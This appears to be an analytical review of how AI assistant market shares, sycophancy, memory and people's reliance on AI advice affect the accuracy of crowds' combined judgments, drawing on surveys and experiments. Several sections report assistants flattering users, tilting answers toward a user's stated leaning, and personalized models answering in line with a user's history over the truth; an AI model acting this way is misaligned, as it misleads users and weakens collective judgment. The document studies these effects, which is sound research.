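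Phones also influence which assistant people use. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) attributes part of Gemini's growth to its integration with Android, Google's phone operating system. A survey described in PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* asked people who had used a phone's built-in assistant which ones they used. Forty percent named ChatGPT, 40 percent Gemini and 37 percent Google Assistant, an older product that Google was preparing to retire. Many of them probably still used Google Assistant because it came with their phones.

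Employers and schools choose an assistant for their staff and students when they buy licences. Microsoft's Copilot is the clearest case in Zou's survey, where 20 percent of its users had a plan from work or school and 8 percent paid for one themselves. For ChatGPT the figures were 7 and 25 percent. A company licence gives the same assistant to colleagues who will later meet and compare their conclusions.

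Price also pushes many people the same way. Zou asked respondents to choose between pairs of hypothetical plans that differed in price, privacy and advertising. They gave price as the main reason for 38 percent of their choices, more than any other factor. About two-thirds of ChatGPT's users and more than four-fifths of Gemini's have no paid plan, so most people are choosing among free versions. Paid plans are less concentrated. Multiplying Zou's usage figures by the share of users with a paid plan gives ChatGPT about 38 percent of all paid plans, and a concentration index of roughly 0.23.

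A company's reputation can lead people to switch assistants quickly, for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In early 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of War, while Anthropic, which makes Claude, declined to work with the Pentagon. Huang reports that Americans' removals of the ChatGPT app peaked in the week of March 9 at roughly 200 percent above the usual level, and that many of the people who removed it appeared to switch to Claude. From March 1 to 5, Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT. These people were all reacting to the same news, so their choices were far from independent, but the market became less concentrated because they left the largest assistant for a much smaller one.

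Public rankings could instead draw people to the same assistant. The best known, Chatbot Arena, shows volunteers two anonymous answers to the same prompt and ranks models by which answers people prefer. A model can take first place by winning slightly more than half of these contests, and if everyone followed the ranking, that small lead would be enough to make everyone use it. People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to accuracy, since a volunteer who doesn't know the answer may prefer a wrong one that is clear and confident. Rankings probably don't have much influence on ordinary users so far. Awan and colleagues found no significant difference in user satisfaction between Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, although the three perform differently on benchmarks.

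Finally, two brands may depend on one company's models. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. In January 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced that Apple would base its next generation of models, including those behind Siri, on Gemini. An iPhone owner who has never opened Gemini could then get much the same advice as someone who uses it daily. If every Copilot answer came from the model behind ChatGPT, adding Copilot's 4 percent share to ChatGPT's 58 percent would raise the index from 0.41 to 0.46. Combining Gemini's share with that of a popular phone assistant could raise it much more.

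### Do people match the assistant to the question?

People do favor different assistants for different broad types of work. Claude's share of coding tasks is almost five times its overall share, and Zou found that Copilot's share is roughly twice as high for work as for personal matters. In interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), participants also described splitting a single job between assistants. One drafted an essay in ChatGPT and then had Claude polish the style.

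Zou treats the 43 percent who named different main assistants for different tasks as people who deliberately choose an assistant for each task. Some of them probably do, but a person who uses Copilot at work because the employer pays for it, and ChatGPT at home, would give the same answers. The other 57 percent used one assistant for every kind of task they reported. Zou's task categories are also broad. Questions about inflation, medication and tenancy law all count as requests for information, and even a careful user may take all three to the same assistant.

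In another survey, 60 percent of consumers turn to ChatGPT for shopping and 57 percent to Gemini, while for entertainment the figures are 65 and 59 percent. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* concludes that consumers switch by task, but these figures are, if anything, evidence against this. If people considered one assistant better for shopping and the other better for entertainment, the two assistants' shares would differ more for each task.

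Choosing the most accurate assistant for a question is harder than choosing one for a type of work. A programmer finds out within minutes whether the code runs, which may be why people's choices differ most from their usual ones in coding. Someone who asks what inflation will be in a year has to wait that long to check the prediction and will probably have forgotten it by then. People could check sources instead, but many don't. The Reuters Institute found that, across 27 countries, 9 percent of people used chatbots for news and 4 percent said they always or often clicked through from AI to the original reports, so fewer than half of the users check regularly, even by their own account.

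People's reported preferences suggest that habit matters a good deal. In Awan and colleagues' survey, ChatGPT users who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had switched from a competitor, which the researchers interpret as an effect of trying it first. The two groups may also have wanted different things from the start, and few people can have switched to ChatGPT from a competitor by late 2025, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An assistant's memory of past conversations strengthens the habit. One participant in *One Is Not Enough* kept using Gemini for questions about hobbies because its memory already included their passion for birds.

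Trust is also closely tied to experience. In Zou's survey, 76 percent of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. For ChatGPT, the figure among non-users was 54 percent. Using an assistant might teach people how good it is, but people who already trust an assistant are also more likely to start using it, and the survey can't separate these two effects. Zou also didn't compare people's trust with the accuracy of the answers they received. In the metawisdom experiments, the most popular aid was never the most accurate.

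Some people use more than one assistant instead of choosing between them. Four participants in *One Is Not Enough* checked important information with a different assistant. One pasted ChatGPT's answer into Gemini, asked it to find supporting evidence, and then took the evidence back to ChatGPT for assessment. This can expose an invented source, but it is a weak second opinion because Gemini was given the first answer and told to support it. Asking both assistants the original question separately would better show whether they disagree.

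### Spreading out or gathering

Awan and colleagues expect several assistants to survive by specializing, and the market has been moving in that direction. ChatGPT's worldwide share fell below half in early 2026, and according to Huang, Claude's US share rose from 4.4 percent to nearly 14 percent in the year to May. But ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek still accounted for nearly 90 percent of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter. Gemini's gains, which may come partly from Android and Google's search page, make chatbot use less concentrated but also extend the reach of a company whose summaries most people already see.

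Further competition among chatbots might change less than these shifts suggest. If American use became as dispersed as Sensor Tower's worldwide figures, the concentration index would fall from 0.41 to 0.31. The error variance that people take on from their assistants would then fall by about 15 percent if the correlation between different assistants' errors were 0.2, but by less than 3 percent if it were 0.77. Specialization would help more if it led people to assistants that were better at their particular question, but so far the evidence for such matching comes mostly from coding.

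People who use no chatbot are an important check on an assistant's influence over majority votes. ChatGPT is the main assistant of 58 percent of American AI users, but about half of adults don't use chatbots, so its users make up only about 29 percent of adults, too few to decide every vote on their own. On closely divided questions, however, copying by 9 percent of voters can reverse a 55 percent majority, and that is equivalent to just under a third of the people who mainly use ChatGPT.

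## Whether one assistant gives everyone the same answer

The calculations so far assume that an assistant gives all its users the same answer. But two people who ask ChatGPT about next year's inflation may get different figures. The model generates its words partly at random, so even identical questions can produce different answers. The answer also depends on how people phrase the question, what the assistant has stored from their earlier conversations, and any opinion they express. Whether these differences make a crowd more accurate depends on what causes them.

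### Random differences

Suppose inflation turns out to be 3 percent and an assistant's predictions average 4 percent, with a standard deviation of half a point from one conversation to the next. If a million people ask it separately and adopt its answers, their average will be 4 percent and the crowd error will be 1. Predictive diversity will be 0.25 and average individual error will be 1.25, so the diversity only offsets the individual error it adds. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) makes the same point about panels of AI judges that share a preference.

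Random variation between users' answers does reduce the crowd's expected error compared with giving everyone the same randomly generated answer. If the company generated one prediction and sent it to all million users, they would share its random error as well as its bias, and the expected crowd error would be 1.25.

If everyone in a yes-or-no vote asks the assistant separately and follows its answer, the majority tends to choose the answer the assistant gives more often, whether or not it is right. The same reasoning underlies Condorcet's jury theorem.

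The random part of a forecast seems to be fairly small. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) used a model to generate three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses. Only about 4 percent of the variance in the forecasts was between repeated forecasts for the same response, and the rest was between responses. The 4 percent figure also depends on how much the survey responses differed, so it isn't the share of the model's error that was random.

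*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports a more direct test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model. The researchers ran it twice on the same questions, using the median of five answers as each forecast. Between runs, its probabilities changed by an average of 6 percentage points, and 12 percent of its forecasts flipped. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, this noise adds only about 0.003 to the model's Brier score. The three models in Spiro's study scored between 0.16 and 0.18, so removing that much noise would hardly have improved their scores. Single answers from Qwen would vary more than these medians.

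The formula for mixtures of assistants can include this variation. Let *q* be the error correlation between two people who ask the same assistant, and *r*, as before, the correlation between people who ask different ones. Then

crowd's error variance = v × (qH + r(1 − H))

The earlier formula assumed that *q* was 1. If a tenth of the error variance is random, *q* is 0.9, and a population that all uses one assistant has an error variance of 0.90 *v*. If people use different assistants, with the American concentration index of 0.41 and a correlation of 0.77 between assistants, the error variance is 0.82 *v*. That is a reduction of about 9 percent, compared with 14 percent when *q* is 1.

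### Advice that leans toward the user

Other differences depend on who is asking. Assistants tend to flatter users and agree with them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes experiments in which numbers in a prompt shifted models' estimates, even when the numbers carried no direct information about the answer. Someone who asks whether inflation will reach 6 percent might therefore get a higher forecast than someone who asks whether it will reach 2 percent.

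Suppose an assistant starts from its own prediction and moves a fraction *k* of the way toward the user's first guess. The user then moves a fraction *w* of the way from that guess toward the advice. The assistant's adjustment only reduces its influence, because the final estimate is the same as if it had given everyone its own prediction and users had given that prediction a weight of *w*(1 − *k*) instead of *w*.

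The table uses the two crowds from the first section. Inflation turns out to be 3 percent, the assistant's own prediction is 4 percent, and people move their predictions halfway toward the advice.

| Crowd's average before advice | Crowd error without advice | Crowd error if everyone hears "4 percent" | Crowd error if the advice is halfway between 4 percent and the user's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
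| 5 percent | 4 | 2.25 | 3.06 |
| 3.1 percent | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The tailored advice is worse for the inaccurate crowd and better for the accurate one. It preserves about 56 percent of the original diversity in both crowds, compared with 25 percent when everyone hears the same figure, so people keep more of both their knowledge and their errors.

Advice can also go beyond the user's own view, for example by telling someone who expects high inflation that it will be even higher. An assistant might add one point to its estimate for people who lean high and subtract one for people who lean low. These adjustments cancel in the average if the population is evenly split, but if 70 percent lean high, the average advice is 0.4 points too high. Flattery can therefore exaggerate a bias that most people already share.

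An assistant that changes its answer after hearing a user's opinion may be responding to evidence or may be sycophantic. A shopkeeper who expects higher prices, for example, may have just heard from suppliers. *BASIL* (2025) separates the two explanations by asking a model for a probability in three versions of a question: with no opinion, with a third party's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. If the probability changes more with the user's opinion than with the third party's, the extra change is a sign of sycophancy.

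### An experiment with flattering advice

The best evidence on whether flattery makes people's judgments diverge comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They recruited about 1,500 American adults through Prolific in March 2026 and gave each person ten tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included splitting money between savings and shares, sharing $3 with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings and estimating someone's tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann took the set from an earlier economics study, so they couldn't pick tasks that suited a particular result.

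Participants read about a task and said which way they were leaning, such as toward sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". For some tasks they then decided without advice, and for others they first spent about three minutes talking with a standard chatbot or a more flattering one. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and their instructions were the same except that the more flattering one was told to help participants feel confident about their leaning.

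The standard chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument when that argument supported the participant's leaning than when it opposed it. An AI model counted the arguments. Human raters who checked a sample of conversations agreed with the model 79 percent of the time, more often than they agreed with one another.

Nevertheless, the standard chatbot brought people's choices closer together. Without advice, the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both groups moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only the task about how much people would pay for coffee showed even weak evidence of a wider gap.

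| Compared with no chat | Standard chatbot | More flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between opposite-leaning users, in standard deviations | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Error on tasks with a correct answer, in standard deviations | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Confidence on tasks without a correct answer, in standard deviations | +0.13 | +0.20 |

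The more flattering chatbot had no clear effect on the gap. Its effect on accuracy is also uncertain, because adjusting for differences between tasks and participants shrinks the reduction in error from 0.10 to 0.04. The same adjustment does not change the reduction for the standard chatbot. On tasks without a correct answer, the more flattering chatbot made people more confident than the standard one did.

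Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. When asked what a sycophantic chatbot would do, 82 percent predicted that it would push people with opposite leanings further apart. Only 10 percent predicted convergence at least as large as the experiment found. That comparison uses a smaller estimate of the convergence, 0.134 standard deviations, based on how sure participants were in three two-option tasks rather than which option they chose. The survey had just asked the experts about sycophancy, which may have led them to overestimate its importance.

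Conlon and Schwardmann think flattering advice brought people together because they learned from it while allowing for the flattery. In their model, the assistant has an estimate of the best answer and shifts it toward each user's leaning. If users know how large a shift to expect, they subtract it, so people on both sides move toward the assistant's original estimate. The shift drives them apart only to the extent that it is larger than they expected.

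Two findings fit this explanation. People converged more when the chatbot mentioned more checkable facts, though this is only a correlation. People who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for less frequent users, perhaps because the frequent users knew what to expect.

The standard chatbot was more sycophantic than about three-quarters of the 102 other models to which Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages. Those models came from 17 companies and included GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. Participants rated the more flattering chatbot as slightly less useful, which gives companies little reason to make their models more flattering.

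The study measures the gap between two groups' average choices and the size of individuals' errors, not crowd error. Both can shrink while the crowd becomes less accurate. Suppose the true value is 100, and half of a crowd guesses 80 and half guesses 120. An assistant suggests 110, and everyone moves halfway toward it, to 95 and 115. The gap falls from 40 to 20 and the average individual error falls from 20 to 10, but the crowd's average moves from 100 to 105, and crowd error rises from 0 to 25. If the assistant had suggested 100, the gap would have shrunk just as much and the crowd's average would have stayed at 100.

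The two groups' movements nearly cancel when combined across all 30 tasks, but the average choice may still have changed within individual tasks, because a large increase in one could offset a large decrease in another. Seven of the tasks have correct answers, so a reanalysis could calculate crowd error for those.

The conversations were also more uniform than ordinary ones. Participants started with a prepared message that described the task and their leaning, and only about 14 percent of them edited it. In everyday use, people mention different facts and ask different questions, so the advice they receive may vary more.

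### What assistants remember

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can keep information about a user from one conversation to the next, as *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. This memory can make the answers an assistant gives one user more alike, and less like the answers it gives other users.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, measured the first effect. They took 1,000 preferences from real conversations with chatbots and wrote a related open-ended question for each. For example, if someone had asked for one kind of program in Python, the new question might ask which programming language to use for another kind. They put each question to six models ten times and counted the meaningfully different answers.

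Without memory, GPT-6 Sol gave an average of 3.7 different answers in ten attempts at a question. With memory, it averaged between 2.2 and 2.8, depending on which of five memory systems it used. Across all the models, the ten answers were essentially the same for about 6 percent of questions without memory and about 34 percent with it. Rewording each question in ten ways made the answers more varied, but they were still less varied with memory than without it. Asking GPT-6 Sol to reason for longer tended to reduce variety slightly.

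Each test used one user's history, so these results don't show whether two users with different histories would get more similar answers. Their answers might well become less similar as each model adapts to its own user. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 writers who shared an AI model and found that their language was three times as diverse with full personalization as with none. But the simulation concerned writing style and assumed how people and the model would influence each other. *More Is Not More* (2026) tested real models and found that assigning them different personas made their opinions more varied. Specifying just a role produced most of the gain, and further details about the person added little.

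A crowd's accuracy depends partly on what the assistant remembers about each user. When helping people predict inflation, an assistant that remembers that one user runs a trucking company and another manages apartments might ask them about fuel costs and rents, which helps each of them use what they know. If it remembers only that one likes optimistic answers and the other distrusts the government, its predictions for them may differ for reasons unrelated to inflation. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that personalized models sometimes answer factual questions in line with a user's history instead of the truth. Such errors cancel across a population only if people's histories shift the answers in different directions by similar amounts.

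### Similar words and similar predictions

The best-known claim that AI models all give the same answers concerns writing and ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected real requests that have many good answers, such as writing a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They compared the answers using software that represents each text as a list of numbers and scores how similar two texts are, up to a maximum of 1.

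When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar independent answers to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues compared them with randomly paired answers, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but the answers in most of those pairs were to different requests. They acknowledge in a revised version of the paper that this isn't a matched baseline.

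In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the similarity in the original study comes from answering the same request. But not all of it does, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

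Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 percent of the answers included a river. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Rewording the requests, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés, made the answers less similar and the most common idea less dominant, but it didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas.

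Neither study shows that models' answers are less varied than people's. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from online workers but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Even a perfect measure of similarity between texts wouldn't show how similar their predictions are. "Inflation will be 2 percent next year" and "Inflation will be 6 percent next year" are nearly identical sentences that make very different forecasts, and two essays with nothing else in common can both predict 4 percent. Only the predictions enter the formula for crowd error, so a text similarity of 0.8 can't substitute for an error correlation of 0.8.

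Shared ideas can still affect a crowd indirectly, by changing the estimates people make after reading them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's choices tended to follow the arguments the chatbot made. An assistant that gives everyone the same reasons to expect high inflation could raise all their estimates without mentioning a figure.

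## What happens to crowds whose members take AI advice

The effect of an assistant's error on a crowd depends on how closely people follow its advice. If people give the advice a weight of *w*, the crowd's bias becomes (1 − *w*) times its original bias plus *w* times the assistant's error.

Suppose an assistant's estimate is 10 units too high and everyone moves their own estimate 30 percent of the way toward it. If the crowd's average was unbiased, it ends up 3 units too high, and adding more members won't remove that error. If the average was 15 units too low, it ends up only 7.5 units too low (0.7 × −15 + 0.3 × 10). The table assumes that people's own estimates have a standard deviation of 20.

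| | Unbiased crowd, alone | Unbiased crowd, with advice | Crowd 15 too low, alone | Crowd 15 too low, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 | +3 | −15 | −7.5 |
| Crowd error | 0 | 9 | 225 | 56 |
| Predictive diversity | 400 | 196 | 400 | 196 |
| Average individual error | 400 | 205 | 625 | 252 |

In the unbiased crowd, advice cuts the average individual error almost in half but makes the crowd's average less accurate. An experiment that measured only individual error would show a large improvement in both crowds.

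The table's figures are for very large crowds. Private noise matters more in a small group, and advice reduces it. Ten unbiased people have an expected crowd error of 40 without advice (400 ÷ 10) and about 29 with it (9 + 196 ÷ 10). Advice stops helping once the group has more than 22 members. For 1,000 people, it raises the expected crowd error from 0.4 to about 9.2.

The biased crowd would become more accurate by giving the advice more weight, up to 0.6, where the crowd's error and the advice's error cancel. If both erred in the same direction, the gain would be small: a crowd that started 15 units too high and moved 30 percent of the way toward advice that was 10 units too high would still be 13.5 units too high.

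The crowd's accuracy also depends on who follows the advice. Suppose half of the biased crowd is 30 units too low and the other half is exactly right. If only the mistaken half takes the advice and moves 60 percent of the way, the average weight on the advice is still 0.3, but the crowd ends up 3 units too low instead of 7.5. Selective reliance like this requires people to have some idea of when they are wrong and when the assistant is.

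### How far people follow the advice

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimates people's reliance on AI using data from an earlier experiment called ChatBench. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions on math, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an answer from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and could change their own. Kong and colleagues analyzed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent with AI, yet the workers gave the AI's evidence only 28.5 percent of the ideal weight.

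This figure is a weight on the strength of evidence, measured in log-odds. It is not the *w* in the formula, and its similarity to the 0.3 in the example is a coincidence. An AI answer with a 95 percent chance of being right influenced people roughly as much as one with a 70 percent chance should have. That is still enough to change the mind of anyone less than 70 percent sure. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they adopted its answer 70 percent of the time, so a small weight on the evidence produced a large shift in their answers.

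The ideal is also demanding. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's reliability on each question by asking it up to 50 times, but the workers saw only one response, so some of their apparent distrust may be reasonable caution.

Workers helped by GPT-4o were right 85.1 percent of the time, compared with 88.4 percent for GPT-4o alone. A simulated rule that followed GPT-4o on 92 percent of disagreements would have raised the workers' accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, but it would also have left a crowd very few disagreements through which to correct GPT-4o's mistakes. Kong and colleagues measured only individual accuracy, so their data don't show which effect would matter more.

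Their model also covers cases where the AI relies on evidence that a person already has. The person may treat the AI's answer as fresh confirmation and count the same evidence twice, so a weak AI can make people less accurate than they were alone. But at the level of trust these workers showed, even people who ignored the overlap completely would become less accurate only if they already had more than about 86 percent of the AI's evidence. The estimated overlap was about 20 percent in math and close to zero in moral reasoning.

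*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people often followed AI advice even when it was wrong. This part of the study used 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, drawn from tests of specialist knowledge, reading comprehension, fact-finding and spotting deceptive AI behavior. Forty-six participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They adopted a suggestion 77 percent of the time when the model was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong.

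The advice raised individual accuracy from 28 to 38 percent, about the same as the model's own. Nearly all of the clear improvement was on questions the model got right, where accuracy rose from 44 to 61 percent. On questions the model got wrong, it rose from 19 to 25 percent, which could be chance. So wrong advice didn't measurably reduce individual accuracy, mainly because few people knew the answers to those questions anyway. It could still have made a crowd less accurate by leading people who would have given different wrong answers to give the same one, but Xu and colleagues' measure of reliance doesn't test for that.

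The questions were deliberately hard, and someone who has no idea of the answer has little reason to reject a suggestion. The rate at which people accept wrong answers in general is therefore probably lower than 61 percent.

Agreement between assistants also affects how much people rely on them. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from panels of AIs in three tasks. Small panels made people more accurate than a single AI did, but larger panels brought no further gain. People relied too much on panels that largely agreed, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. This experiment, too, measured individual accuracy, but its results are worrying for crowds because people may trust an error more when several assistants make it than when only one does.

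### One AI and 336 medical trainees

The best evidence on combined judgments comes from lung cancer diagnosis. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Tool and Trainer?*) reports two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China that measured individual accuracy, the accuracy of majority votes, and how often people made the same mistakes.

In the first experiment, 336 trainees with no experience of reading scans attended a lecture and a workshop on ten cases, then classified 30 CT scans as benign or malignant. He and colleagues randomly divided them into four groups of 84. One group had help from an AI during the workshop, one during the 30 diagnoses, one during both and one not at all. The AI was a specialized image-reading system, not a chatbot. It marked the suspicious nodule, listed its features and gave a probability of cancer. Surgery or three years of follow-up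 had established the correct diagnoses, and the AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

He and colleagues measured collective accuracy by forming every possible committee of three within each group and taking a majority vote on each scan. They formed the committees only in the calculation, so members never discussed a case. The *dependence penalty* is the gap between a committee's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if its members' errors were independent.

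| AI help | Individual accuracy | Accuracy of three-person votes | Expected if errors were independent | Dependence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
| Diagnoses only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |

Without AI, voting added less than 3 percentage points to individual accuracy. When everyone had help from the same AI while making their diagnoses, voting added about 7 points. People became more accurate individually, and their remaining errors became less alike.

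He and colleagues found the same pattern in their index of common errors, which counts, for each mistake a person made, how many others in the group misread the same scan. The average fell from 47.1 without AI to 25.7 with AI during the diagnoses. Part of this fall occurred because a group that makes fewer errors has fewer to share. If all scans had been equally difficult, chance alone would have produced averages of about 27 and 20. Shared mistakes were therefore about 76 percent more common than expected by chance in the group without AI and about 26 percent more common in the group with it.

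One adviser can have this effect if people already share mistakes that the adviser doesn't make. Suppose novices read ten scans, three of them deceptive. Each deceptive scan is misread by 80 percent of the novices, and each of the other seven by 10 percent. Individuals are right 69 percent of the time, and the majority of a large panel is right on seven scans. An AI then advises them, reading the deceptive scans correctly but getting one easy scan wrong. With its advice, the share of people who misread each deceptive scan falls to 30 percent, and the share who misread that easy scan rises to 40 percent. Individual accuracy rises to 81 percent, and the majority is right on all ten scans because only a minority now misreads any of them.

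This depends on people rejecting enough of the AI's errors, which the trainees did. Those who had the AI only during the diagnoses followed it on 77 percent of the scans it got right, the same rate as in Xu and colleagues' study. But they followed it on only 33 percent of the scans it got wrong, compared with 61 percent in that study. If they had accepted wrong advice 61 percent of the time, their individual accuracy would have been about 71 percent, still better than with no AI. But most trainees would usually have been wrong on the five scans the AI got wrong, so a large panel would have repeated its errors.

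The trainees had several advantages that someone asking a chatbot about inflation lacks. The scan stayed in front of them, so they could compare the AI's reading with the evidence. The AI gave a probability, which may have made its less certain calls easier to overrule. The researchers also warned them that the AI could be wrong and offered bonuses to the most accurate participants.

The AI alone was right 83.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than committees that had its help only during the diagnoses. Committees that also had its help during the workshop were right 88.8 percent of the time, so their members contributed something beyond the AI's own answers.

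Trainees who had the AI only during the diagnoses raised fewer false alarms but missed about 29 percent of cancers, compared with 21 percent for those without AI. The committee accuracy figures count both kinds of error equally, although a missed cancer is usually worse. Trainees who had AI in both stages did not miss significantly more cancers than those without it.

AI help during the workshop alone had a less favorable effect on committees. Individuals improved, but the dependence penalty rose from 5.1 to 6.4 points. He and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes people's errors more alike. The index of common errors supports this less clearly, since shared mistakes were still about 72 percent more common than chance, close to the level without AI. By either measure, help during the workshop didn't scatter people's errors as help during the diagnoses did.

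In the second experiment, 240 other trainees read the same kind of scans. One group had the AI for the first 15 scans but not the next 15. On those later scans, its members were right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 77.8 percent for a group that had never had AI. Its majority votes were right 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 82.1 percent for the other group, and its dependence penalty was 2.6 points instead of 5.2. People had apparently learned from the AI without learning to make the same mistakes. He and colleagues suggest that comparing the AI's reading with one's own attempt teaches each person something different, but they didn't measure this directly.

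A third group saw only the marked nodule and the probability of cancer during the workshop, without the list of features. Its members were 82.4 percent accurate individually and 86.1 percent accurate as committees, and the dependence penalty was 5.8 points. Again, training people with AI examples improved their accuracy more than it improved the value of a second opinion.

### Forecasters with a chatbot

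A careful observer can partly see the answer in a lung scan. Forecasts are closer to the inflation example, but few experiments have measured how AI advice affects a crowd's combined forecast.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of crowds whose members take AI advice. In November 2023, its 991 participants forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including a stock index, the dollar's value in rubles and the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea. Some could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a "superforecaster", one of the unusually accurate people studied by forecasting researchers. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. A control group could consult an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

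Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo made individuals more accurate. The average error was 24 percent lower than the control group's with the superforecasting version and 28 percent lower with the deliberately bad one. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance, and it depended heavily on one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the improvement was 41 percent with the superforecasting version and 29 percent with the bad one.

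Schoenegger and colleagues also tested the accuracy of the groups' combined forecasts. They had predicted that people who consulted the same model would give similar answers, making the groups less accurate. The data didn't consistently support this. But the study asked six questions, so each group produced only six combined forecasts, however many people took part. That is too few to rule out a loss of accuracy on other questions. The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't compare AI advice with no AI advice.

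Surprisingly, the overconfident version helped people even though its own forecasts, when the researchers asked for them, were too high on all six questions, in one case by 471 percent. People who consulted it evidently didn't just copy its forecasts. Participants could type any number, and some of the unaided guesses were wildly wrong, so even a poor forecast may have helped by showing people roughly how many digits the answer should have. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment doesn't isolate the reason for the improvement.

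The two versions' own forecasts also illustrate bracketing. The superforecasting version was too low on five of the six questions. If half of a crowd had adopted its forecasts and the other half had adopted the overconfident version's, the crowd's average would have been more accurate than the superforecasting version on two questions. On one of these, about the Bitcoin network, errors of −49 and +57 percent would have averaged to about +4 percent. On the other four questions, the overconfident version's errors were too large for an equal split to help.

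Later work hasn't filled the gap. The 2026 survey mentions another experiment on people working with AI but calls it a preliminary pilot. Conlon and Schwardmann's study of flattering chatbots didn't measure crowd error. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* tested combinations of people and models, and adding even the best human expert to Gemini 2.5 Pro made its rankings less accurate. But the experts had no AI help, so that result is about averaging separate judgments, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favors, rather than how advice affects people.

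### Metaculus before and after ChatGPT

Another way to look for an effect on crowds is to compare their forecasts before and after AI assistants became widely available. Spiro did this with 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the site's combined forecast just before November 2022 with the first one recorded after February 1, 2023, to see whether it had moved toward the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

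The crowd's movement had a correlation of 0.20 with the direction of the models' forecasts. But this may be because the crowd's later forecast and the models' forecasts were both closer to the truth than the crowd's earlier forecast. After Spiro accounted for movement toward the actual outcome, the crowd had moved only 2.3 percent of the remaining distance toward the models' forecasts, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.36).

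That percentage is similar to a weight on advice for the whole crowd. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.3 percent, so the data are hard to reconcile with a crowd that moved 30 percent of the way toward such forecasts, but they don't rule out a small effect. If the true figure were 2.3 percent, a study of this size would have had only a 23 percent chance of detecting it.

This test might miss an influence for other reasons. Metaculus combines forecasts by taking a median that gives more weight to recent ones, so a few people who copied an assistant would barely change it. The forecasters are also unusually skilled. Judging by the Brier scores on Spiro's larger set of questions, mixing in a small weight on even the best model, Claude, would have improved the crowd's forecasts only if the correlation between Claude's errors and the crowd's was below about 0.72.

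Timing is a bigger problem. Forecasters in early 2023 couldn't consult GPT-4o or the other models because they hadn't been released. Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025 and used them as a stand-in for what the first version of ChatGPT might have told people. ChatGPT was only two months old when the forecasters made their predictions, so many may not have asked it anything. The study therefore provides little evidence about crowds in 2026, when far more people use much better assistants.

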